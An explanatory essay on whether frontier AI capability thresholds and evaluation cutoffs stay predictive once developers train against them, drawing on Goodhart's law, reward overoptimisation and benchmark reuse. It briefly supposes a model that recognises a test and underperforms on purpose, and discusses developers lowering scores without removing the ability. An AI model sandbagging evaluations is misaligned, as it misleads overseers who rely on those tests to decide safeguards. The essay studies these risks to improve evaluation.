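# Do published AI capability thresholds stay predictive once developers train against them?

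## Thresholds, cutoffs and what they are supposed to predict

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an AI developer, or a law, requires stronger safeguards for a model. Under a typical threshold, once a model could give real help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon, the developer must protect the model against theft and block misuse before releasing it. Heavy safeguards cost money and slow work down, and many models are too weak to need them, so developers test each new model and apply the safeguards only to those that reach the threshold.

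AI companies began publishing such thresholds in September 2023, in voluntary documents usually called frontier safety policies or frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve published policies, nine of which have capability thresholds.

Nobody can observe a threshold directly. "Real help to a novice" describes something that would happen in a makeshift laboratory, and no developer will run that experiment to its end. Developers instead choose a test score, or some other measured result, as the sign that a model has or has not reached the threshold. That result is the evaluation cutoff. People often use "threshold" for both, which obscures the difference between a real-world capability and a test result.

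The companies that train the models also know the tests, and in many cases wrote them. They can choose training data, rewards or model versions based on how they affect the score, a practice called training against an indicator. The score may then change without any change in the ability. How much this undermines a cutoff depends on what people wanted it to predict.

### From threat model to safeguard

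OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version the company was still applying in September 2026, shows the full chain most clearly. It begins with a threat model, an account of how AI could lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines "severe" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI worries that AI could give terrorists the expertise they lack, making attacks with known agents more likely and more frequent.

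OpenAI derives its High capability threshold from this. A model reaches High when it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, someone with only a basic relevant technical background, who is trying to create a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same novice could have done with the tools available in 2021. A further threshold, Critical, covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or that can carry out the whole engineering cycle without a human.

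OpenAI runs automated tests and sets a cutoff for each one in advance, at a level of performance that indicates the model may have reached the threshold. It calls these cutoffs "indicative thresholds". The biology tests ask for sensitive information about five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the results alongside other evidence and doesn't have to follow the scores. It can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive" such as a wet-lab study or probing by outside experts. If the group finds that the model is at High and the company's leadership agrees, OpenAI must have stronger security controls in place, and must have safeguards against misuse before any external release.

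Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has been at version 3.4 since 8 July 2026, contains a very similar threshold. It covers AI systems that can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The policy names concrete safeguards, which Anthropic calls its ASL-3 protections: classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, access controls for trusted users who need exemptions, and security measures. But Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. It relies on reasoned argument instead, and promises a public risk report every three to six months. This choice is defensible given how weak the tests are, but it leaves outsiders without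 a fixed number to hold the company to.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) uses "critical capability levels" as its main thresholds. Each is the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. In version 3.0, which METR quotes, the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers a model that gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Version 3.1 has the current wording and adds a lower tier of "tracked" levels for lesser but still significant risks. The cutoffs are "alert thresholds", which can combine test results with expert judgment. When a model reaches one, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan.

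| Framework | Threshold for biological weapons | Sign that a model has reached it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Meaningful help to a novice making a known threat, against 2021 tools | Scores fixed in advance, then expert judgment | Stronger security; misuse safeguards before external release |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Significant help to people with basic technical training | No tests fixed in advance; a reasoned case in risk reports | ASL-3 protections or better |
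| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm (wording of version 3.0) | Alert thresholds that can mix scores and expert judgment | A response plan, usually with security and deployment measures |

The thresholds look alike, but a finding under one does not apply to another. A different baseline alone can change the result. A new model that adds nothing to what last year's model offered can still count as High if it is compared with the tools of 2021, but not if it is compared with last year's model.

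These documents began as voluntary commitments, but parts of them now have legal backing. According to METR, signatories of the Code of Practice under the EU AI Act must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one the model has not reached, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework that covers how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

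### Three predictions behind one score

Suppose a model scores below the cutoff on a biology test and the developer releases it without extra safeguards. That decision rests on three separate predictions.

One claim is that the model lacks the ability even when somebody tries hard to bring it out. This effort, called elicitation, includes careful prompting, tools, repeated attempts and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task). OpenAI tests with its highest-capability settings and the best available scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. It also uses a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, since a refusal would hide what the model can do. For a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) it plans to release, OpenAI would also use fine-tuning, because an attacker could do the same. Even then,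 it treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what people will later get the model to do.

In October 2024, looking back on the first year of its policy, Anthropic acknowledged that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, including best-of-N, which takes the best of several attempts, and chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low, but these were standard methods that a determined outsider would have used.

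A developer also predicts what the ability would lead to in the world. A score can accurately reflect what the model can do but poorly predict the danger. The test contains questions about troubleshooting a procedure, while the threshold concerns a person who has to obtain materials and carry out the procedure by hand without attracting attention. A model could answer every question and still leave that person unable to complete the procedure. It could also do poorly on expert questions and be a very useful tutor for a beginner. These would be failures of predictive validity, which is how well a score forecasts what a model can do, or what happens, outside the test. OpenAI describes its automated tests as proxies and keeps the slower deep dives to check them.

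For AI research the gap is smaller, because the developer is itself the user that matters. Google DeepMind notes that it can look at how far its own research has sped up, in addition to running tests. Anthropic's threshold for automated research rests partly on this kind of observation. It is met if AI progress runs, or looks likely to run, at twice its earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause. It is also met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In Anthropic's worked example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms, which together give nine times the "effective" scale. A year at double the rate brings two such years of progress, or 81 times the scale (9 × 9). This threshold depends much less on a proxy test, but a doubling can be measured only after the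 models responsible have been at work for a while. That is presumably why Anthropic also counts a doubling that it merely expects.

The remaining prediction is about the next model. Testing takes time and happens at intervals, while the developer keeps training. An alert threshold at Google DeepMind therefore has to give warning if a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. This requires forecasting the abilities of systems that do not exist yet, and whose training methods the developer may not have chosen yet. In its first policy, Anthropic tried to quantify this with a margin it called a 6x scaling buffer. A year later, it reported that its evaluations in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not predict it confidently. It had relied instead on past observations and rough estimates, which it considered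 acceptable while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale.

Evidence for one of these predictions does little to support the others. If a fine-tuned version of the model also scores low, that supports the claim about the model but doesn't show whether the test resembles the work of making a weapon. A trial with real novices provides evidence on that question, but only for the model in the trial. It doesn't predict what a successor released six months later with better tools could do.

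### Ruling out, ruling in and the safety buffer

Developers can use a low score to show that a model has not reached a threshold (a rule-out) or a high score to show that it has (a rule-in), but the two need different tests. A rule-out works best with a task that is easier than the activity the threshold describes. For example, a model that cannot explain routine laboratory work is unlikely to coach a beginner through a weapons project. Passing the easier task proves very little, so a rule-in needs a test about as demanding as the activity itself. Such tests are slow and expensive.

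There is therefore a wide middle ground in which a model has passed the easy tests but nobody has shown that it can do the dangerous thing. Such a model has failed a rule-out without meeting a rule-in, so we can't conclude that it is either dangerous or safe. OpenAI aims for tests with both high precision (few false alarms) and high recall (few misses), but on any one imperfect test, lowering the cutoff to catch more dangerous models also flags more harmless ones. Misses are the more serious error when a test is used for a rule-out.

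OpenAI's model Astra was in this middle ground in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability in cybersecurity. On 1 September, 25 days later, it published *Path to Astra*, which drew on further evidence and concluded that the model did meet the threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step.

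The middle ground can last much longer than that. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its AI research threshold, then defined as the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. In the same update it admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model so that it would not rely on that judgment alone.

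An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model with ordinary safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A safety buffer quantifies that distance as a margin between the evaluation cutoff and the capability threshold. For a rule-out to be safe, the margin has to cover both measurement error and later gains in capability.

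An invented example shows the arithmetic. A test has 200 questions, and experts judge that a model able to answer 70 per cent of them would give a novice real help. The developer then works downwards from 70:

- 6 points for chance. With 200 questions and a score in the forties, the standard error is about 3.5 points, and 1.645 times that gives a one-sided 95 per cent margin of roughly 6.
- 8 points for elicitation, if outsiders with better prompts and tools have typically gained that much over the developer's own result.
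- 12 points for progress, if scores rise by 2 points a month and the next full assessment is six months away.

The buffer is 26 points and the cutoff is 44. A score of 41 therefore counts as ruling out that a model is dangerous, while a score of 52 leaves open whether it is.

If progress doubles to 4 points a month, the allowance for progress grows to 24 points and the cutoff drops to 32. The developer can then no longer rule out the model that scored 41, even though the model hasn't changed. Testing every three months instead of every six would bring the cutoff back to 44. Google DeepMind says it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress exceeds what the buffer allows for.

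The 70 is the weakest number in the example because it is an expert guess about how answers on a test translate into help for a person, while the subtractions rest on things a developer can measure. If the 70 should have been 55, the whole buffer is in the wrong place, and a more careful estimate of chance won't fix that. None of the subtractions accounts for a model whose training has lowered its score without removing the ability.

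### Incentives in both directions

Developers want high scores on public benchmarks, the standard tests that customers, investors and journalists use to compare models. But they may well want low scores on tests for dangerous capabilities, because high scores on those bring obligations.

Those obligations can be heavy. OpenAI committed itself to halt further development of a model at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published between the two Astra announcements, reported that stricter security for the company's research had brought "great cost and delays". A significant number of workloads were still on hold until they met the new standard. Monitoring alone took about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Part of this was a response to a separate security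 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the strictest requirements applied to Astra because it *might* be at Critical, so they took effect before OpenAI had a rule-in.

Developers' incentive to report low scores is more likely to bias their judgment calls about testing than to make them fake results. Someone has to decide how many weeks to spend on elicitation, which version of the model to test and when an ambiguous result is good enough, and the people deciding know which answer would delay the release. The incentive alone is not evidence of faking, and OpenAI announced the Astra finding itself, against its short-term interest.

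A developer can face pressure both to raise and to lower its score on the same test. METR notes that when Anthropic assessed the biological risks of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its evidence included accuracy on LAB-Bench, an openly available biology benchmark. A company that hopes to sell to research biologists would want a high score, but it would also have a reason to want a low one, since a high score could require stronger safeguards. An outsider who sees only the score cannot tell which pressure was stronger.

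How far to trust a test result depends partly on which score the developer wanted. If a developer trained hard for a high score and the model still did badly, the model probably lacks the ability, and that conclusion deserves some trust. High scores on such a test need checking. If the developer would prefer a low score, a low score is doubtful evidence that the ability is missing. Google DeepMind reasons along similar lines about AI research, where it does not expect other groups to put in significantly more effort than it does itself. The same reasoning doesn't apply to biology, because an attacker has far more reason than the developer to find out how well the model could teach someone to make a weapon.

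## Why a measure weakens when developers train against it

Economists and social scientists encountered this problem long before anyone tested a language model. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about UK monetary policy, claimed that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). For instance, a central bank might notice that one measure of the money supply moves with inflation and start setting policy by it. Banks and borrowers then adapt, and the measure stops tracking inflation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin.

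The psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people rely on a number for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts whatever it was meant to monitor. His argument applies to a company with a reason to skew its test results. The economist Robert Lucas criticised forecasts that assume people will behave under a new policy as they did under the old one. The same criticism applies to a threshold that experts calibrated on models built before the threshold existed.

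These warnings don't explain how the link between a number and its meaning breaks. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, using a set-up very close to an evaluation cutoff. A regulator cares about a goal G but can see only a proxy M, and accepts anything whose M is at least c. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the regulator accepts models *below* the cutoff instead, but the same reasoning applies. The "regulator" can be a government or a company's own safety group.

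### Four ways the link can break

A score is ability plus some error, so anyone who picks a model for its score is partly selecting for error. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart. Suppose a developer has many versions of a model, and their true abilities average 50 on the test's scale with a standard deviation of 10. The test adds random error with a standard deviation of 5. Ability then accounts for 100/125, or 80 per cent, of the variance in scores. A version that scores 40 is ten points below average, but on average only 80 per cent of that gap reflects ability, so its expected ability is 42. If the developer releases the lowest-scoring version, that model will usually be slightly more capable than its score suggests.

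Every imperfect measure has this effect, but two points is a small error that a safety buffer can absorb. Whether the error stays small depends on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the effect stays weak when errors follow a normal distribution. If huge errors are common enough (technically, if the errors have a power-law tail thicker than that of the goal), the relationship between score and goal can reverse among the top scores, because an extreme score then mostly reflects an extreme error.

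Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a measure into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. Similarly, experts might set a cutoff after studying models that scored between 30 and 60, all of which had learned biology from general text. If a later model scores 85 after heavy practice on exam-style questions, nobody has observed how much a model like that helps a novice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp. A buffer based on ordinary measurement error does not protect against such a change.

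Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention breaks the connection between a measure and what it is meant to track. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains students in test-taking. Scores on two different tests had correlated partly because some students were better at taking tests, so they are likely to correlate less after the training. In biology, laboratory knowledge normally raises both a model's test score and its usefulness to a novice. A developer who drills the model in the answer format raises only the score, while one who removes the papers behind the test questions from the training data lowers the score but may leave most of the knowledge in place. Either can happen through lack of foresight, without any intent to deceive.

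The adversarial variant involves another party with its own goals. The usual example is a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. With a capability threshold, the other party could be the developer, or a team within it that wants to ship the model. A developer allowed to keep adjusting a model until its score drops below the cutoff benefits from any adjustment that lowers the score, and the easiest one may leave the ability intact. The model could also be the adversary, if it can recognise a test and has some reason to do badly on it.

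A suspicious score does not by itself show which of the four variants is at work. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on evaluation and safety, treats them as "candidate analogues, not diagnoses", each of which needs evidence of its own mechanism. Telling the variants apart matters in practice because adding questions to a test reduces random error but does nothing about a developer who has trained on the question format.

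### One ability, two scores

A simple curve from educational testing, the Rasch model, shows how a score can cross a cutoff while the ability stays put:

pass rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty answers half the questions correctly. If the difficulty is 0 and the cutoff is 50 per cent, a model with an ability of 0.8 scores 69 per cent, so it is over the cutoff and needs safeguards.

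Suppose the developer's training lowers the model's performance on this test alone, by as much as a drop of 1 in ability would. The formula now uses 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and the score falls to 45 per cent. This is under the cutoff, so the developer releases the model without safeguards. On any other test of the same skill and difficulty, the model would still score 69 per cent.

The reverse case is a false alarm. A model with an ability of −0.3 scores 43 per cent, which is under the line. The developer then trains it on similar questions to improve its standing on public benchmarks, which adds a test-specific shift of +1. The formula now uses 0.7 and gives 67 per cent, so the developer has to pay for safeguards on a model that is no more capable than before. If this happens often, people will have good reason to stop taking the test seriously.

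We can't tell from the score alone which case applies, because it gives us one equation with two unknowns, ability and shift. The formula gives 45 per cent for an ability of −0.2 with no shift, 0.8 with a shift of −1, or 1.8 with a shift of −2. An audit test, a fresh test of the same ability that the developer hasn't seen, provides a second equation. If the model scores 69 per cent on the audit test and the two tests are equally hard, the shift on the original test must be about −1.

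A shift of this size matters only near the cutoff. A model with an ability of 3 would drop from 95 to 88 per cent and still need safeguards. But developers gain most from a small change in the score when their model is close to the cutoff.

### When a published cutoff changes the models

A developer who knows the cutoff can train the next model with it in mind, so the cutoff helps to shape the models it is supposed to sort. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of this kind of feedback, in which a prediction is performative when acting on it changes the outcome. For example, if a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, the high rate makes default more likely.

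Statisticians ordinarily look for the rule that makes the smallest errors on a fixed body of data. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the data depend on the rule, writing D(θ) for the data that appear once people act on rule θ. A rule is at a stable point if it is the best rule for the data it produces, so re-estimating it on those data gives the same rule again.

A made-up example shows how a cutoff could reach such a point. Suppose a model dangerous enough to need safeguards would naturally score 70. Once a cutoff is published, developers lower these models' scores by 10 points, plus half a point for every point the cutoff is below 70, because a stricter cutoff catches more models. The regulator starts with a cutoff of 70, finds dangerous models scoring 60, and lowers the cutoff to 60. Developers then lower scores by 15 points, so the next cutoff is 55, then 52.5, and the cutoff eventually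 settles at 50. There, developers lower scores by 20 points, dangerous models score exactly 50, and the regulator has no reason to change the cutoff again.

If developers instead pushed by a full point for every point of extra strictness, the cutoff would drop by 10 points each round and never settle. For it to settle, the reaction has to be weak enough for the corrections to shrink. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that repeated re-estimation converges on a single stable point if ε < γ/β, where ε is how strongly the data react to a change in the rule. γ is the least that the loss, or penalty for errors, curves as the rule changes, and β is a limit on how fast the loss's slope can change.

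A sudden jump in the reaction to a prediction can remove the stable point. In one example, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so re-estimating the prediction flips it between 1 and 0 forever. Capability cutoffs are prone to such jumps because safeguards switch on at a single score. A developer whose model scores just over the cutoff has a strong reason to lower the score by two points, while one far below it has no reason to do anything. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, notes that performative prediction assumes a smooth response and doesn't model what the people responding want. I would be wary of assuming a smooth response when a handful of companies are reacting to a legal cutoff.

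Even a stable cutoff may do a poor job of separating dangerous models from harmless ones. Suppose half the developers lower their scores by 20 points and the other half don't. Equally dangerous models then score 50 or 70 depending on who built them, and a cutoff low enough to catch them all will also flag many harmless models from the honest developers. The regulator may have no better cutoff to choose, but the test is now much less useful.

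A record of accurate predictions is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictors can shape outcomes and still make forecasts that are computationally indistinguishable from what happens. This feedback can also make a good threshold prediction look bad. If a developer adds safeguards after finding that a model is dangerous, and no attack follows, the finding may look like a false alarm.

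### What happens as optimisation continues

The cleanest measurements of how quickly a proxy fails come from reward models. A reward model is a learned model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and developers train language models to produce answers that it scores highly. Gao and colleagues studied how the answers' real quality changes as that training continues. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, held back a tenth for validation, and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold reward.

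At first the gold reward rose along with the proxy. Later it fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

- Best-of-n sampling, where the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning, where training changes the language model itself: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold reward, measured relative to the starting model's average, so R(0) = 0. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the starting model's. The coefficient α determines the early gains, and β determines how fast further optimisation reduces them. Gao and colleagues estimated both coefficients from the data, and their values depend on the proxy and the method.

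For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, it peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 raises d to about 3.2 and lowers the gold reward to 1.16. Someone who could see only the proxy would choose the best of 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks when log d = α/β − 1.

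Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. They also found that larger proxies had a smaller β, so they held up better under optimization. Surprisingly, a larger language model didn't exploit the proxy any more than a smaller one did, though they compared only two sizes.

They link the curve to two of Manheim and Garrabrant's variants. Regressional error explains part of why the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy. But with normally distributed error alone, the gold reward would never fall, so they attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, in which the language model drifts towards answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. They did not expect adversarial Goodhart because they considered the models of 2022 too weak for it. They cautioned that their formulas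 might no longer hold once models could manipulate the proxy, and today's models are far more capable than those of 2022.

A capability cutoff can become less reliable well before gold reward peaks, because the cutoff depends on the level of the score, and the gap between proxy and gold reward is already growing while both are still rising. But a reward model gives feedback on a huge number of answers during training, whereas a developer may run a capability test only a few times. The two cases are most similar when a developer trains on material made to resemble the test.

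Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimising a proxy becomes harmful. Gao and colleagues could forecast how the gold reward would change because they had gold reward values to fit their curve to. A developer working towards a biology test has no such true values, so Maier and colleagues seem right in practice. Replacing the proxy during training should help. Under untested simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance d among k successive reward models adds βd log k to the final gold reward. Replacing the proxy does not reduce the regressional part of the error.

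### Benchmarks that survived years of reuse

The standard tests in image recognition suggest that optimisation does not always ruin a measure quickly. By 2019 researchers had spent most of a decade tuning models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on CIFAR-10, a smaller one. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both, using the same sources and the original labelling instructions, and ran the old models on the new pictures.

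Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test than on the original, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test, but their ranking barely changed. The early network AlexNet came 64th on both versions of ImageNet, and the original leader fell only to third. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning, so if tuning had inflated the scores, their advantage should have shrunk on the new images, but it grew slightly. Each extra point on the original ImageNet test went with about 1.1 points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 with about 1.7.

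Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably just harder. They compared three new ImageNet sets that differed in how readily workers had agreed that a picture matched its label. Average accuracy ranged from 2 points above the original to 12 points below it. Using a model of skill minus difficulty, much like the curve above, they also showed how a harder test can lower every score without changing the models' ranking. A test-specific shift, by contrast, affects only one model.

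In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues later found a statistical bias in how the new set had been matched to the old one. After they corrected for it, only about 3.6 (±1.5) of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained unexplained. Some of that remainder could still be overfitting. Recht and colleagues had acknowledged that they couldn't rule out a roughly equal loss for all models.

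This is good evidence that the benchmark kept measuring progress, but it is less reassuring about a fixed cutoff. By Recht and colleagues' fitted formula for ImageNet (new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2), a model that scores 80 per cent on the old set gets about 69 on the new one. A rule that applied at 70 per cent would cover the model on the old set but not on the new one, even though both sets came from nearly the same procedure and models kept their ranking.

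Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, also provides evidence about levels. It splits each test set at random into a public part, whose scores entrants see during the competition, and a private part, whose scores decide the winner. The two parts are therefore equally hard in most competitions, and a gap between their scores points to overfitting or chance. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions and one with more than 35,000. Public and private scores mostly agreed closely, and even among the best entries any overfitting typically amounted to less than one percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions usually had tiny test sets or a split that wasn't properly random.

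### Why reuse did less harm there

The results are better than the theoretical worst case. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives bounds on the error for k models and a test of n items. The error should be on the order of √(log k / n) if people choose all the models before seeing any scores, but it can reach √(k/n) if they use each score to choose the next model. For 20 models, ignoring constant factors, the worst case is about 2 percentage points on ImageNet's standard test of 50,000 images and about 32 points on a 200-question test.

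ImageNet stayed well clear of the worst case partly because its models were so alike. Across 66 of them, Mania and colleagues found that a typical pair agreed on 85 per cent of images, meaning both were right or both were wrong. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have agreed on 62 per cent. Models that get the same items right also get lucky on the same items, so choosing the best of them can't add much luck to the score. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) found that, for any pair of models on ImageNet, the chance that the weaker one was right where the stronger one was wrong was under 9 per cent. Researchers may also have unintentionally protected the test by building only on results that beat the previous best, and so learning little from the rest.

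This protection probably extends to a developer choosing among near-identical versions of one model. It is weaker across model generations, when the training data, tools and methods all change.

Frontier developers also decide what goes into training and can add material that resembles the test. Training text from the web may contain the test questions themselves. Kaggle entrants had the test questions but not the answers, and the ImageNet models mostly learned from one fixed training set. Neither study covers optimisation through the choice of training data, which affects the model far more directly than choosing between finished versions.

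Small test sets are also easier to overfit through reuse. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to guard against this, and one of the Kaggle outliers had a public test set of only 90. A 10,000-question test on dangerous laboratory work would be very hard to produce because the questions need expert authors and careful handling.

A capability threshold also has to predict more than a Kaggle score does. A private Kaggle test set normally comes from the same pool of data as the public one, while a threshold concerns what a person could do in a laboratory with the model's help. In the competition with the largest gap between public and private scores, the two test sets were not random samples of the same data. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that such mismatches may be a more pressing problem than reusing test sets.

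Incentives differed too. A Kaggle entrant gained nothing by overfitting to the public scores, because the private scores decided the prize, whereas a developer may face a decision based on the same test it used during development. Kaggle entrants and ImageNet researchers were also trying to score well, so neither study shows how reliable a test remains when the developer would prefer a low score.

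## First check: which model was tested and what it was trained for

A score describes one version of a model, run with particular settings. Developers make many versions of each model, and the one behind a published score may not be the one that customers or the developer's own staff use. This should be checked first, because a careful analysis of the test is wasted if the score came from a different model. It is also easy to check, since the work is mostly reading documents and comparing dates.

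The questions below go in order. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights from some point in training, and a system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model.

| Question | Where to look | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which checkpoint did the testers run, and with what tools and computing power? | System card; outside testers' own reports | An exact version and date |
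| Did the developer release that checkpoint, and what do its own staff use? | System card, read against the outside testers' reports | Later changes to the model; unreleased models |
| How many versions did the developer score, and which score did it report? | The test owner's records, if any exist | The number of versions and the discarded scores |
| Did training include the test's public items, or practice environments modelled on it? | Training section of the system card; the test owner's announcements | Practice environments |
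| Did the people training the model know the cutoff? | Date of the framework, against the dates of training | Whether they saw scores along the way and acted on them |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether a developer softened or withheld a bad result. Outside testers can provide some of this information, but developers have a lot of influence over when those testers work, what they test and what they publish.

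METR (2026) disclosed these limits in its summary of its test of Claude Opus 5.5. It had ten business days of access and ran five tasks. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. The work was not meant to verify that the model complied with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policy, so a press report that "METR tested the model" doesn't mean METR found it to be below a threshold.

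### When the tested version is not the one in use

In December 2024 ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI, tested a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, the preview scored 75.7 per cent within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. The o3 that OpenAI released the following April scored 41 per cent at its low setting, according to The Decoder. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, which also accepted images and had less computing power available per question.

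Several things changed at once, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed to the drop of about 35 points. The lower score is the better guide to what an ordinary customer could do, while the higher one is more relevant for OpenAI's own staff or for a thief who stole the preview's weights and could afford to run them.

An early version of a model can also be weaker than the released one. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated that it could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. But Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal checkpoint from a much stronger version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April. Results from the UK AI Security Institute, collected in R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT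 5.5*, also show improvement between checkpoints. One completed a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer one did so in 6 of 10, though ten attempts each is weak evidence by itself. Even so, the 16-hour estimate is probably too low for the released model.

The most disputed case is Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, presents two products built on one underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi, that the evaluation group METR received an earlier version, called Model 3 Early. He quotes a description of it as "stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model". Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists METR among the outside groups that tested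 "the underlying model" before release, which a reader would naturally take to mean the released version.

Mowshowitz thinks it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened parts of the released model to stay under its threshold for AI research. His only evidence for this conjecture is that the earlier version was stronger, which later training for other purposes could also explain. He also says that Anthropic declared the threshold met the day after the release anyway, because of what it expected from future models. Any weakening would therefore have gained it very little. Anthropic does not appear to have replied to the suggestion. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), on 5 November, before the release, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on the company's pace of progress and where it stood against its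 policy.

METR tested the stronger version and thought it unlikely, though uncertain, that this model could fully automate AI research at Anthropic. If METR is right, the weaker version shouldn't be able to either, so the mismatch weakens METR's finding less than one might expect.

For AI research, though, the users who matter are the developer's own staff, so weakening the public version changes nothing if they keep using the stronger one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic also finished training a newer, unreleased model, Model 4, in September or October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that counting unreleased models raised the estimated pace of Anthropic's progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times its earlier rate.

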